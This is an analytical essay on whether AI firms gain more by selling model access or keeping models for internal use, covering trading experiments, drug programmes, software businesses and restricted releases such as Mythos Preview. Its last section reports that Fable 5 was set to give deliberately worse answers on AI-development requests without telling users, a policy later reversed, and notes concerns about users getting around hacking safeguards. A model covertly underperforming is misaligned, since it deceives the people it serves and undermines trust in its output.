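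*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang, 2023) is one of the best-known historical tests. Lopez-Lira and Tang gave ChatGPT news headlines from after the end of its training data and asked whether each was good or bad for the company's share price. They then simulated buying the shares with good news and short-selling those with bad news. ChatGPT's answers predicted later price movements, especially for small companies and after bad news. Shares in small companies cost the most to trade, and strategies that trade them have the least capacity, so returns before costs overstate what a large firm could earn. In a later version, Lopez-Lira and Tang found that the returns fell as more people used language models, as we would expect from Kyle's model.

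In the autumn of 2025, the start-up Nof1 ran a live test called Alpha Arena, in which six models each got $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency contracts for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22% and a DeepSeek model gained 5%. The other four, from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, lost between 31% and 63%. The test was far too short to rank the six models, and much better ones have since replaced them all. It mainly shows how volatile the results are when models trade with borrowed money.

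Traders often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, roughly its average yearly profit divided by how much that profit varies from year to year. A strategy with a ratio of 1, which is respectable, needs about four years of results to show, by the usual statistical standard, that its profits are unlikely to be luck. A strategy would need a ratio of about 3 to pass the same test in five months, which is within a typical capability lead. Fast traders who make thousands of small bets a day can reach that ratio, but few slower strategies do. An AI firm that trades on longer-term forecasts may therefore lose its capability lead before it can tell whether those forecasts gave it an edge.

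Professional opinion on using models for research is mixed. Mannix (2026) reports in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants* that progress in mathematics has made it plausible for models to help. Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, is more doubtful in Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*. Taylor finds the tools most useful for exploring and implementing ideas from experienced researchers, and says they are poor at generating good ones. Their training data contain an enormous amount of bad trading research and little or no good research, because people who find something profitable don't publish it.

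Taylor also says that signals developed with AI often look very good in historical simulations and then add much less in live trading, even when researchers take strict precautions. A model that can test thousands of ideas will find many that worked in the past by luck. Faster research makes this worse unless the firm also raises its standard of proof.

An AI firm could answer part of this criticism by hiring good quants and training a model on their private research, which Taylor's firm can't easily do with a model it rents. But the AI firm's success would then depend on those quants as well as on its capability lead, and a trading firm with a slightly weaker model could use the same method.

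### Data, infrastructure and capital

Amadeo Alentorn, who runs systematic share funds at Jupiter Asset Management, told Hedgeweek that AI has made simple trading models easy to build but that competing at the highest level still requires huge investment. Jupiter has collected live data for 20 years, so it knows exactly what information it had on any day in that period. Its records of past trading costs also help it estimate the cost of future trades. Alentorn said this kind of data cannot be bought.

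Alentorn manages $30 billion this way and has some incentive to tell investors that newcomers can't compete. The article is also about small new funds, whereas an AI firm already has chips and engineers. A firm that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing could probably afford the rest of the infrastructure.

Data are a more serious obstacle. Blockworks cites a Jane Street researcher who measures the firm's largest datasets in petabytes, or millions of gigabytes. *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the investment firm Bridgewater gives its AI systems its own research and more than 100 million documents from 135 outside sources. Coatue, another investment firm, has kept decades of notes on its decisions and their results. An AI firm could license many of the outside sources, but it can't recreate 20 years of notes,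 and it could learn about trading costs only by trading, probably losing money at first.

These firms also use AI already. A commenter on Abramovitch's essay had the impression that the major quant firms were slow to change and weren't making full use of frontier models, which would leave room for an AI firm. Abramovitch disagreed, and thought the industry might be the second most enthusiastic about AI. Hedgeweek's list of trading firms with dedicated AI research groups, which includes Hudson River Trading, XTX Markets and Optiver, suggests that Abramovitch is right. Their use of AI weakens the case for a trading business inside an AI firm, because its competitors would have nearly as good a model and much better data.

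An AI firm would gain the most from trades that depend more on general reasoning than on private data or speed. For example, it might predict from a long legal filing whether a merger will go through. Robinson's newsletter has reported that an AI system at the hedge fund Balyasny beat the market's odds on merger deals, which supports the idea that models can find such an edge, although that system belongs to a hedge fund rather than an AI firm. Trading on headlines is less promising, because a large model takes time to answer and a trader using a smaller one may act first.

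### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

The clearest link between trading profits and a leading AI developer is High-Flyer, the hedge fund in Hangzhou, China, that funded DeepSeek. High-Flyer used machine learning to trade Chinese shares and managed over 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) at its peak in 2021. It spent about 1 billion yuan on a cluster of around 10,000 Nvidia chips. Its co-founder Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023.

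High-Flyer shows that trading profits can fund AI research without any income from selling access. But it was already profitable using models trained on market data before DeepSeek had built a language model, so its success doesn't show that an AI lab can become a good trading firm.

The cluster also cost only about $150 million, roughly a day and a half of Anthropic's computing costs at its third-quarter 2026 rate. DeepSeek could work with so little partly because it trained its models very efficiently and, according to Anthropic and US security agencies, distilled stronger ones. It then published its main models for anyone to download, although High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, could have kept them for trading. Perhaps High-Flyer didn't think exclusive use was worth much, or Liang cared more about research and reputation than about the extra profit.

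High-Flyer also found that trading success can be hard to repeat when managing more money. It apologised to investors for poor returns in late 2021, soon after its assets had peaked.

### Situational Awareness and the value of foresight

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started the hedge fund Situational Awareness to invest in companies that would benefit from AI. The fund is a test of something close to Hirshleifer's idea, that someone who understands early where AI is going can profit from other companies' shares. The test is imperfect because Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI and had published his main predictions in an essay, while an AI firm would know more about its own next model.

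The fund did extremely well until the summer of 2026. In the second quarter it invested heavily in the memory-chip makers Micron and SanDisk, and its holdings in the two reached about $11 billion, according to 证券时报's *罕见爆仓，华尔街巨头巨亏1000亿，发生了什么？* (2026). In July Micron's shares fell 29% and SanDisk's fell 47%. Sen and Saini report that the fund's portfolio lost 67% of its value that month.

Borrowing explains how the loss became so large. The fund's investments were worth three to four times its own capital, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). At three times, a 22% fall in the investments wipes out about two thirds of the capital, and at four times a 17% fall is enough. As prices fell, the fund's banks demanded more collateral, and it had to sell most of its listed shares at a discount to Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund firm. The discount was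 about 10%, according to 证券时报, which would cost another 30% of the capital on investments worth three times the capital. Citadel's main fund had gained about 0.45% in July before the deal and ended the month up 5.9%.

Aschenbrenner had already said in 2024 that avoiding catastrophic losses was the first priority when betting on AI, and that timing and sequence were crucial. Semafor compared the collapse to that of Archegos, an investment firm that failed in 2021 after borrowing to make a few very large bets.

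Foresight may still have been profitable. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund was up 88.5% after fees for the year to September, despite losing 65% in the third quarter. Its investors' money must therefore have grown to about 5.4 times its starting value by the end of June. But borrowing magnified those gains as well, so we can't tell how much came from foresight and how much from taking large risks in a rising market. The September figure also predates a further fall in AI shares in October.

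Roytburg reports that rival traders also worked out what the fund held and bet against it. After the losses, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, subpoenaed banks for information about the fund's trading, according to Fortune (2026). Such an inquiry doesn't mean that the fund did anything wrong. But lenders and regulators can see much of what a trader does when it operates on this scale with borrowed money.

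An AI firm that made the same bets would risk even more than Aschenbrenner did. If AI shares fell, its trading business would lose money just as investors became less willing to fund its research. It could reduce that risk by betting against AI shares, but those bets would pay most when its main business was doing badly, making them more like insurance than a way to profit from its lead. Jane Street, which had a stake in Situational Awareness, lost about $15 billion in July, partly on that stake and partly on Asian shares. Doherty and colleagues report that it had still made more than $40 billion in net trading revenue by mid-August, though 证券时报 gives that total for the previous twelve months. An AI firm without such a large and varied trading income would be much less likely to survive a loss of that size.

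## Building and buying businesses

Besides trading, an AI firm could earn money from a private model by owning an accounting practice, a drug company or a software company and using the model to run it better than competitors run theirs. The business's customers would buy accounting services, drugs or software without using the model themselves.

### What an owner keeps

An AI firm can capture more of its model's value to a business by owning the business than by selling it access. Suppose an accounting practice pays its staff $60 million a year, makes an annual profit of $15 million and would cost ten times that profit, or $150 million, to buy. If the model can do a third of the staff's work, it saves $20 million a year. An AI firm selling access might charge 30% of that saving, or $6 million. If it owned the practice, it would keep the full $20 million, and the practice's existing profit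 would cover a financing cost of 10% a year on the purchase.

These numbers are invented, but they show roughly how much an AI firm would have to buy. Replacing Anthropic's $68 billion of yearly sales with savings of this kind would take 3,400 such practices, which would cost $510 billion.

The owner would also keep less of the savings once the lead ended. The practice can keep its fees unchanged while competitors have no similar model, but once they can buy one, they will cut their fees to win clients, and most of the saving will go to the clients. If the lead lasts seven months and the purchase and changeover take four, the owner gets three months of savings, or $5 million. Selling access from the first day would have brought in $3.5 million, and the extra $1.5 million might not cover the changeover.

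### Drugs

Outside software, AI firms have gone furthest towards running their own business in drug development. In April 2026 Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, an eight-month-old start-up, for just over $400 million in shares, about 0.1% of Anthropic's value at its last funding round. Coefficient had fewer than ten staff, nearly all of them former researchers at the drug company Genentech, and no known product or revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup*. It had built software that drafts drug research plans, manages regulatory strategy and looks for new drug candidates.

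Orr Inbar, who runs a company that simulates clinical trials, told PharmaVoice after the purchase that he didn't expect Anthropic or OpenAI to launch their own drug programmes. In June, Anthropic announced some for neglected diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. These programmes cover only preclinical work, which comes before any tests on people.

The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases* reports that Anthropic said its drug programmes fit its mission, and that first-hand experience would help it build better models and tools for the industry. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*, adds that Anthropic wanted credibility with the drug companies it sells to. These reasons had little to do with income from drugs, and Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, didn't say what the company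 would do with a promising drug. The programmes are internal use, but so far their main commercial purpose is to help Anthropic sell access.

Anthropic has since expanded this work. In September, Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that life sciences was one of the company's biggest areas of investment and confirmed that it had built a laboratory for physical experiments (Geo News, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug programme*, 2026). A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations and the company's own programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

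Anthropic got its muscular dystrophy research by buying Mithril Medicine, a company that Cody Tranbarger ran alone. Tranbarger had used Claude to coordinate work at 11 outside laboratories and took one treatment from an idea to tests in mice in under 18 months. Human trials could start in late 2028 at the earliest, according to 龙 in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*. Tranbarger's work is good evidence that AI lets one person do the work of a small company. But Tranbarger did it before joining Anthropic, so we can learn little from it about the value of keeping a model private.

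#### Faster design

AI has made the first steps of drug development much faster. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two Claude models designed small proteins to attach to 15 target proteins, in sessions of one or two days with almost no human help. Outside laboratories tested 1,320 designs and found 354 that worked, covering 14 of the 15 targets. Between 23% and 35% of designs succeeded, depending on the model and setup, compared with the usual 10 to 15%. The laboratory tests still took weeks, and a protein that attaches to its target needs much more development before it can become a drug.

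The computing cost was small. The largest sessions could use up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to run specialised design programs. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, that is 17.5 megawatt-hours. Customers would pay about $70,000 to $90,000 for that capacity, based on the earlier estimate. This excludes the computing used to run Claude itself. An AI firm could run hundreds of such projects without turning away many customers, so it has no reason to stop selling access in order to design drugs.

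An AI firm might still want to keep its drug-design abilities to itself. Anthropic blocked protein design in the generally available Claude Fable 5 because the same skills could help someone make a biological weapon. For a while, this gave Anthropic nearly exclusive use of the capability, although its motive was safety rather than profit. It has since opened a programme that gives trusted organisations its strongest models with looser restrictions on biology.

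The partners' results also show that much of the gain is available to customers. At Enveda, a drug developer, Claude checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents and found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, plus seven they had missed. Review time fell from over 25 hours to under three. Enveda can keep most of that saving because it owns the drugs and the factory records, while Anthropic owns neither.

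#### Slow trials

Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, says it takes about 12 years to get from a finished drug candidate to approval. He estimates that AI could cut this to seven or eight years, The Decoder reports. Narasimhan attributes about 40% of the time to slow information and slow operations, which AI can reduce. The rest is mostly the time that cells, animals and patients take to respond, and he doesn't expect it to shrink much. Since 60% of 12 years is 7.2 years, reaching his estimate would require removing nearly all the other delay.

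Most drugs also fail. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* cites figures from the FDA, the US drug regulator, showing that about 70% of drugs pass the first phase of human trials, 33% of those pass the second, and 25 to 30% of those pass the third. So only about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI.

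Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, is one of the most advanced AI-designed drugs. Insilico used AI to find the biological target and design the molecule. It chose the molecule for development in early 2021 and gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, so sales would begin around 2030, about nine years after Insilico chose the molecule. A seven-month capability lead that began in early 2021 would have ended that year.

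The best argument for using a private model to design drugs is that the lead only has to last until the firm patents the molecule. But a rival who catches up a few months later can look for a different molecule that acts on the same target. Competitors will learn which target to pursue, because patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months and companies have to register most later-stage trials publicly.

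An AI firm could avoid the wait by selling a molecule to a drug company before trials, but buyers pay little for a drug that will probably fail. In January 2024 Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that designs drugs with AI, signed research deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis. The two drug companies paid $82.5 million upfront and promised up to $2.9 billion more if the work reached certain milestones, so less than 3% of the potential total was guaranteed.

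As a rough calculation, suppose a drug is worth $5 billion on the day of its approval, 8% of candidates succeed and the discount rate is 10% a year. With a 12-year wait, a new candidate is worth $127 million before the cost of trials. If AI shortened the wait to eight years and doubled the success rate to 16%, which Narasimhan considers possible, the same candidate would be worth $373 million. That could be an excellent business, but a firm would have to start developing about 180 such candidates a year to create as much value as Anthropic's yearly sales. About 29 of them would eventually reach the market each year, compared with the roughly 50 new drugs the FDA approves each year from the whole industry.

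#### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs is closer than Anthropic to using a private model for profit in this industry. It keeps its drug-design system to itself, uses it on its own and its partners' drugs, and expects to earn money from those drugs. In February 2026 it reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's protein model, on a difficult test of how molecules fit into proteins. The company made this measurement itself, but if it is right, Isomorphic has the kind of lead the argument for internal use requires.

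Demis Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021, and five years later it still has no approved drug. It has raised $7.7 billion in three announced rounds, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). When it announced the latest $5 billion in November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results and said it was still preparing for human trials. Investors will evidently fund a private model for years before it produces a drug. But part of the money will go on building the capacity to run trials, which a better model can't replace.

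IBM's experience suggests that buying medical businesses may not save an AI firm time. IBM spent about $4 billion on health-data companies for its Watson system and sold much of the business in 2022, reportedly for about $1 billion. Owning the data did not make up for a system that couldn't do the job. Inbar cited IBM's effort and Google's Verily as large investments that failed, and argued that data and computing aren't enough without people who know which problems to work on. Today's models are far better than Watson, so IBM's failure doesn't mean Anthropic will fail.

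### Software and services

Software has none of these delays. A firm can write a program in weeks, sell it online and learn within days whether customers like it. The leading AI firms already sell programming tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Anthropic also sells a design tool, Claude Design.

These tools are mostly another way of selling access to the model. The simplest test is whether customers can give the model their own tasks. A programmer who pays for Claude Code decides what Claude works on and receives its output, as an API customer does. So do researchers who use Claude Science, a version of Claude connected to over 60 scientific databases and tools and available on paid plans (Anthropic, *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available*, 2026).

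In 2026 OpenAI and private-equity investors set up a deployment company that sends engineers into other businesses to rebuild their work around OpenAI's models. OpenAI is still selling access, along with skilled labour, though this looks more like running a business than selling an API does. The customers still own their businesses, use the model and keep whatever savings are left after OpenAI's fees. The need for skilled labour suggests that many businesses can't get the full value from a model on their own, and an AI firm that bought them would have to do the same work.

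OpenAI also tried something closer to ownership in December 2025, when it took a stake in Thrive Holdings, which buys accounting and IT-services companies, in return for staff and technology. If the companies become more profitable, OpenAI gains as a shareholder without needing $150 million for each one. But it gets only its share of the gain, and it still sells similar models to the companies' competitors.

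| Business | What outsiders get | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Codex, Claude Design and Claude Science | Use of a model through a tool | Sale in another form |
| OpenAI's deployment company | Use of a model, with engineers to install it | Sale in another form |
| Thrive Holdings | Accounting and IT services | Partly owned business that uses a supplier's model |
| Isomorphic's drug-design system | Molecules | Internal use |
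| Anthropic's own drug programmes | Nothing yet | Internal use |
| Meta's advertising system | Better-targeted advertisements | Internal use |

The businesses in the table that make the most money from language models are the tools, which give customers access to the models. Among the internal uses, only Meta's makes a large profit.

### Companies that already own a large business

For a company that already has customers, even a small improvement from AI can be worth billions. If its yearly revenue is B and a model raises it by a fraction g, the model brings in

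gB

a year. For a business with $200 billion in revenue, a gain of 1% is worth $2 billion. A pure AI lab has nothing to multiply by g until it has built or bought a business.

Meta reported in July 2025 that improvements to its advertising models had increased conversions, such as purchases that follow an advertisement, by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. Its advertising revenue that year was about $196 billion. If the improvements raised revenue by 3%, they brought in nearly $6 billion a year. This estimate is rough because Meta did not report the effect on revenue, and advertisers may keep part of the gain by paying less for each sale.

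Google gives a similar figure for AI Max, a set of features that uses its models to match advertisements to searches and adapt the advertisements' text. Google says advertisers who switch it on typically get 14% more conversions, or conversions worth 14% more, at a similar cost. Advertisers who choose to try it may be the ones it suits best. Most of the immediate gain goes to the advertisers, but Google benefits when they respond by spending more. Its search business earned about $225 billion in 2025, so a 1% increase would be worth over $2 billion a year.

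The models Google uses to choose and price advertisements are a better example of internal use than its AI search mode, because neither users nor advertisers can give them tasks of their own. The search mode isn't internal use, since people who type a question into it are using the model directly, even though advertisers pay for it instead of subscribers.

Thompson argued in Stratechery that Meta gives up no other sales by serving consumers, because it has no cloud or enterprise business competing for its chips. This is slightly overstated, because Meta could rent its chips out, as xAI did. But Meta's internal uses would still only have to earn more than the rent it could charge.

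Meta also depends less than the AI labs on having the best model. Thompson recommended that Meta give its new Muse models away, because free models would hurt the labs more than they would hurt Meta. Competitors that download a model still don't get Meta's users, data or advertisers. Meta's success is therefore weak evidence that a capability lead is worth keeping private.

#### Microsoft's order of priority

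Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors in January 2026 that the company gives scarce chips first to its own applications, particularly Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in its office software, and GitHub Copilot, a programming tool. Research and product development come next, and the Azure cloud business gets the remainder. Hood said Azure would have grown by over 40%, rather than the reported 39%, if it had received all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters.

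Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company's own applications have higher gross margins and a higher lifetime value. A customer who rents chips can leave for a cheaper cloud, but office workers who use Copilot probably also use Word, Outlook and their employer's stored files, which makes switching harder. Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot that month. At the list price of $30 a month, those seats would bring in $5.4 billion a year.

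When Microsoft uses its chips for Copilot, it is still selling access to AI, in a more profitable way, because Copilot's users can give the model their own tasks. Only its use of chips for research and development is internal. People sometimes cite Microsoft as a company that makes more from keeping its AI than from selling it, but Copilot doesn't show this. Copilot has also relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so Microsoft's advantage comes more from its office software and customers than from any AI lead of its own.

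### Competing with customers

A pure AI lab that enters an industry will often compete with companies that buy its model. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a programming tool, with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned the shortage of computing capacity. After OpenAI's deal collapsed, Cognition bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access. Cursor, a larger programming tool, also had its access cut off in 2026.

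A customer that depends on a competitor's model risks losing access, paying more for the model than the competitor's own product does, or getting new models later. It can protect itself by using several suppliers or training its own model. Cursor, for example, released its first model for coding agents in October 2025 while still offering Claude and OpenAI's models. The supplier loses a sale each time a customer moves a task to its own model, even if the customer keeps using the supplier's models for other tasks.

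Suppose an AI firm sells R worth of access to an industry each year, at a profit margin of m, and loses a fraction f of those sales by competing there. Entering makes sense only if the new business earns more than

fmR.

Suppose an AI firm sells $1 billion a year to drug companies at a 60% margin. If developing its own drugs drives away a quarter of those sales, it loses $150 million a year. The loss starts at once, but income from a new drug might take eight years to arrive, by which time the firm would have lost $1.2 billion. The loss is smaller during a shortage of computing capacity, as in 2026, because the firm can sell the freed capacity to someone else.

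EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* raised the possibility that drug companies would see Anthropic as a competitor. Choosing neglected diseases is a sensible way to avoid that because it keeps Anthropic out of the markets its customers care about, though it also means giving up the most profitable ones.

Drug companies have kept buying so far. *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reports that Novo Nordisk agreed to use Claude Science in September, about two and a half months after Anthropic announced its own programmes. Bristol Myers Squibb was the latest of the six research partners to join. Their purchases don't show how they would react if Anthropic developed a drug for diabetes, Novo Nordisk's main business. Anthropic may eventually want to, since its medical work is part of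 its plan to show investors that it can keep growing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*.

#### Where competition law applies

US law generally lets a company refuse to sell to its competitors. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the larger owner, partly because it had given up a profitable arrangement to hurt its competitor. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court described that case as near the outer limit of antitrust liability. A dominant AI firm would face more legal risk if it cut off a customer after years of selling it access than if it had never sold access, which is a small reason not to start selling.

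EU law can also require a dominant company to supply a competitor. Under the Court of Justice's *Bronner* judgment (1998), a refusal is illegal if the competitor can't do without the product, the refusal would eliminate competition in the competitor's market, and there is no objective justification. EU law also forbids a margin squeeze, in which a dominant supplier sets its prices so that an efficient competitor can't make a profit. In *linkLine* (2009), the US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against a supplier that had no duty to sell to its competitors.

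Windsurf could still offer other companies' models after Anthropic cut it off, so it would have had trouble proving that Claude was indispensable. Most customers would have the same trouble while several AI firms are nearly tied and open-weight models are only months behind. If a firm had a lead of several years, its customers might be able to prove that its model was indispensable, particularly if they couldn't compete without it. The law is therefore most likely to interfere with the kind of lead that would be most profitable to keep private.

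### Industries that suit a short lead

Few industries would bring an AI firm revenue within a lead of three to seven months. The delays below are rough estimates for a firm that has staff and money but no existing business in the industry.

| Industry | Time to first revenue | Main requirements besides the model | Fit with a short lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and computer games | Weeks to months | Users and support staff | Good |
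| Trading | Weeks to a year | Data, capital and market access | Good, but limited in size |
| Advertising | Years | A large audience and many advertisers | Good only for companies that already have them |
| Accounting and insurance | Months to years | Licences, records and trust | Poor |
| New materials | Years | Laboratories, factories and testing | Poor, except through patents |
| Drugs | Eight years or more | Laboratories, trials and approval | Poor, except through patents |

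A short lead suits industries where the firm gets quick feedback, needs few physical steps and doesn't have to wait for a licence. A programmer can test a new feature on thousands of users in an afternoon, whereas a biologist has to wait for the results of experiments on mice. But competitors in these industries can move just as quickly, so the firm needs to win customers who will find it inconvenient to leave.

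Software is the best option for a pure AI lab, but it would be hard to replace Anthropic's sales this way. Salesforce and Adobe, two of the largest software companies, together earn about $65 billion a year, slightly less than Anthropic earns from selling access. Business customers also increasingly expect software to include an AI assistant, and if the firm used its best model for that, it would be selling access again. To avoid this, the firm could use its best model to write the software, but would have to leave out the assistant or run it on a weaker model.

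## Selling late, selling to a few and selling products instead of models

An AI firm can sell access to its models while holding back part of what it has in five main ways. It can delay the sale and have the model to itself for some months. It can sell only to customers it chooses. It can sell everyone a weaker version and keep the best model for its own work, such as writing software. It can sell the best model but bar some uses of it. Finally, it can sell only products built on the model, such as a programming tool, and close the API that other companies use to build theirs.

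| Course | Exclusive value the firm keeps | Revenue it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed sale | All of it, until release | What the new model would have earned above the old one during the delay |
| Sale to chosen customers | Its advantage over everyone it leaves out | Sales to everyone else |
| Sale of a weaker version | Whatever only the best model can do | The extra that customers would pay for the best model |
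| Sale with some uses barred | The barred uses, if customers can't get around the bar | Sales for those uses |
| Sale of products only | Little, because users can still give the model tasks | API sales |

The cost of a delay depends on what ends the firm's lead. Suppose a new model would add $1 billion a month to sales until a rival matches it, and rivals will do so six months after the firm finishes it, whether or not it is on sale. Holding the model back for two months then costs $2 billion, so the delay is worthwhile only if the firm earns more than $1 billion a month from having the model to itself. But if rivals can catch up only by distilling the model's answers, and need six months from the day it goes on sale, the firm still gets six months of sales, starting two months later. Rivals normally combine distillation with their own development, so the cost is somewhere in between.

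### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It said this was because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In the preceding weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), other AI developers would soon have similar models, and the people who maintain important software needed a head start.

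Project Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 more organisations also got access. In June Anthropic added about 150 others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first group had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

The partners paid little at first because Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free usage, which is less than a day of its sales at the third-quarter rate. After that, it would charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6, its best model on general sale.

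Outsiders soon proposed commercial reasons for the restriction. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) gives three. Two, protection from distillation and the shortage of computing capacity, are also Thompson's. The third is power over companies like Cursor, whose programming tool lets a business switch between AI suppliers without retraining its staff. Cursor can't build on a model it can't use, so some of its customers may move to Anthropic's own tool. The article also points out exclusivity is good marketing. Within days, the board of an Asian bank had called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could join.

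These are all plausible, but none of them requires Anthropic to have earned anything from its own use of Mythos Preview. Nine weeks passed before a general model of the same class went on sale, and Anthropic had used Mythos Preview for some weeks before announcing it. It could have used the model for its own programming and research throughout, though nobody has published an estimate of what that was worth.

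The most obvious way to make money was to sell the flaws themselves. Zerodium, which bought such flaws, advertised up to $2.5 million in 2019 for a single way into an Android phone. Most flaws are worth far less, and selling them would have been dangerous and perhaps illegal. Anthropic instead reported its findings to the software's maintainers. It also gave Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI, access to the model for security work. A firm trying to keep an advantage to itself would be unlikely to begin by sharing its model with competitors.

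Holding back the best model didn't stop Anthropic's business from growing either. It kept selling its Opus models, and by May its customers were paying at a rate of about $44 billion a year. Customers who wanted Mythos Preview couldn't buy a close equivalent elsewhere, so many presumably bought the next best model and waited. A week after Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-5.4 with similar hacking skills, but it too was only for vetted users.

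On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and an updated restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered existing safeguards insufficient for such a model. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, said Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 or other leading models. That gap is a rough measure of the capability customers had lacked before the release.

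Anthropic's prices are better evidence of its motives than its explanations are. If Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to charge for scarcity, the chosen customers should have paid more than the public paid for Fable 5. Anthropic announced the same price for both models at launch, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. By November, vetted organisations could use the newer Mythos 5.2 for $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and the output price was about two thirds lower than in April. The high price in April may have reflected a shortage of chips, but Anthropic did not keep charging its chosen customers a premium.

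### Sales the government stopped

The US government forced some of the restrictions that followed. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't easily sort its customers by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

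The government was apparently worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls in this way. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale.

According to the investor Tunguz, Fable 5 returned on 1 July, though Anthropic ran it only in the United States and charged 10% extra. Anthropic also restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. The order therefore stopped sales of Anthropic's newest public model for about 19 days and did not affect most of its products. Tunguz adds that OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners first, at the government's request. Because the government requested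 it, that limited launch tells us little about what OpenAI would have found profitable.

An order like this makes sales of a new model less dependable, but this one also restricted use inside the company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. A firm that relied on internal use alone would also have had to take the model away from its foreign researchers, and it would have had no revenue from Opus sales in the meantime. Its one advantage would have been that the government might not have noticed the model. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for two months without such an order, and the government issued one only after the general release.

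### The uses Anthropic kept for itself

Fable 5 came with limits on work in cybersecurity, biology and the development of leading AI models. When a filter detected a risky request about hacking or biology, a weaker model answered instead and the user was notified. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that Anthropic's early data showed no such switch in more than 95% of sessions. The filters were still crude enough that "What is protein?" set one off when a writer tried it for Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

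Anthropic at first hid the limit on Fable 5's help with AI development. For example, if someone asked for help with the software that spreads a training run across many chips, the model would give a deliberately worse answer without any notice. Anthropic could do this by rewriting the request or adjusting the model's internal activity. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage from the 319-page document that disclosed the limit. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, and the company argued that the hidden limit would avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms.

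Researchers were furious. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic backed down within two days. It told Goldman (*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It began visibly switching such requests to Opus 4.8, so the limit remained but was no longer secret.

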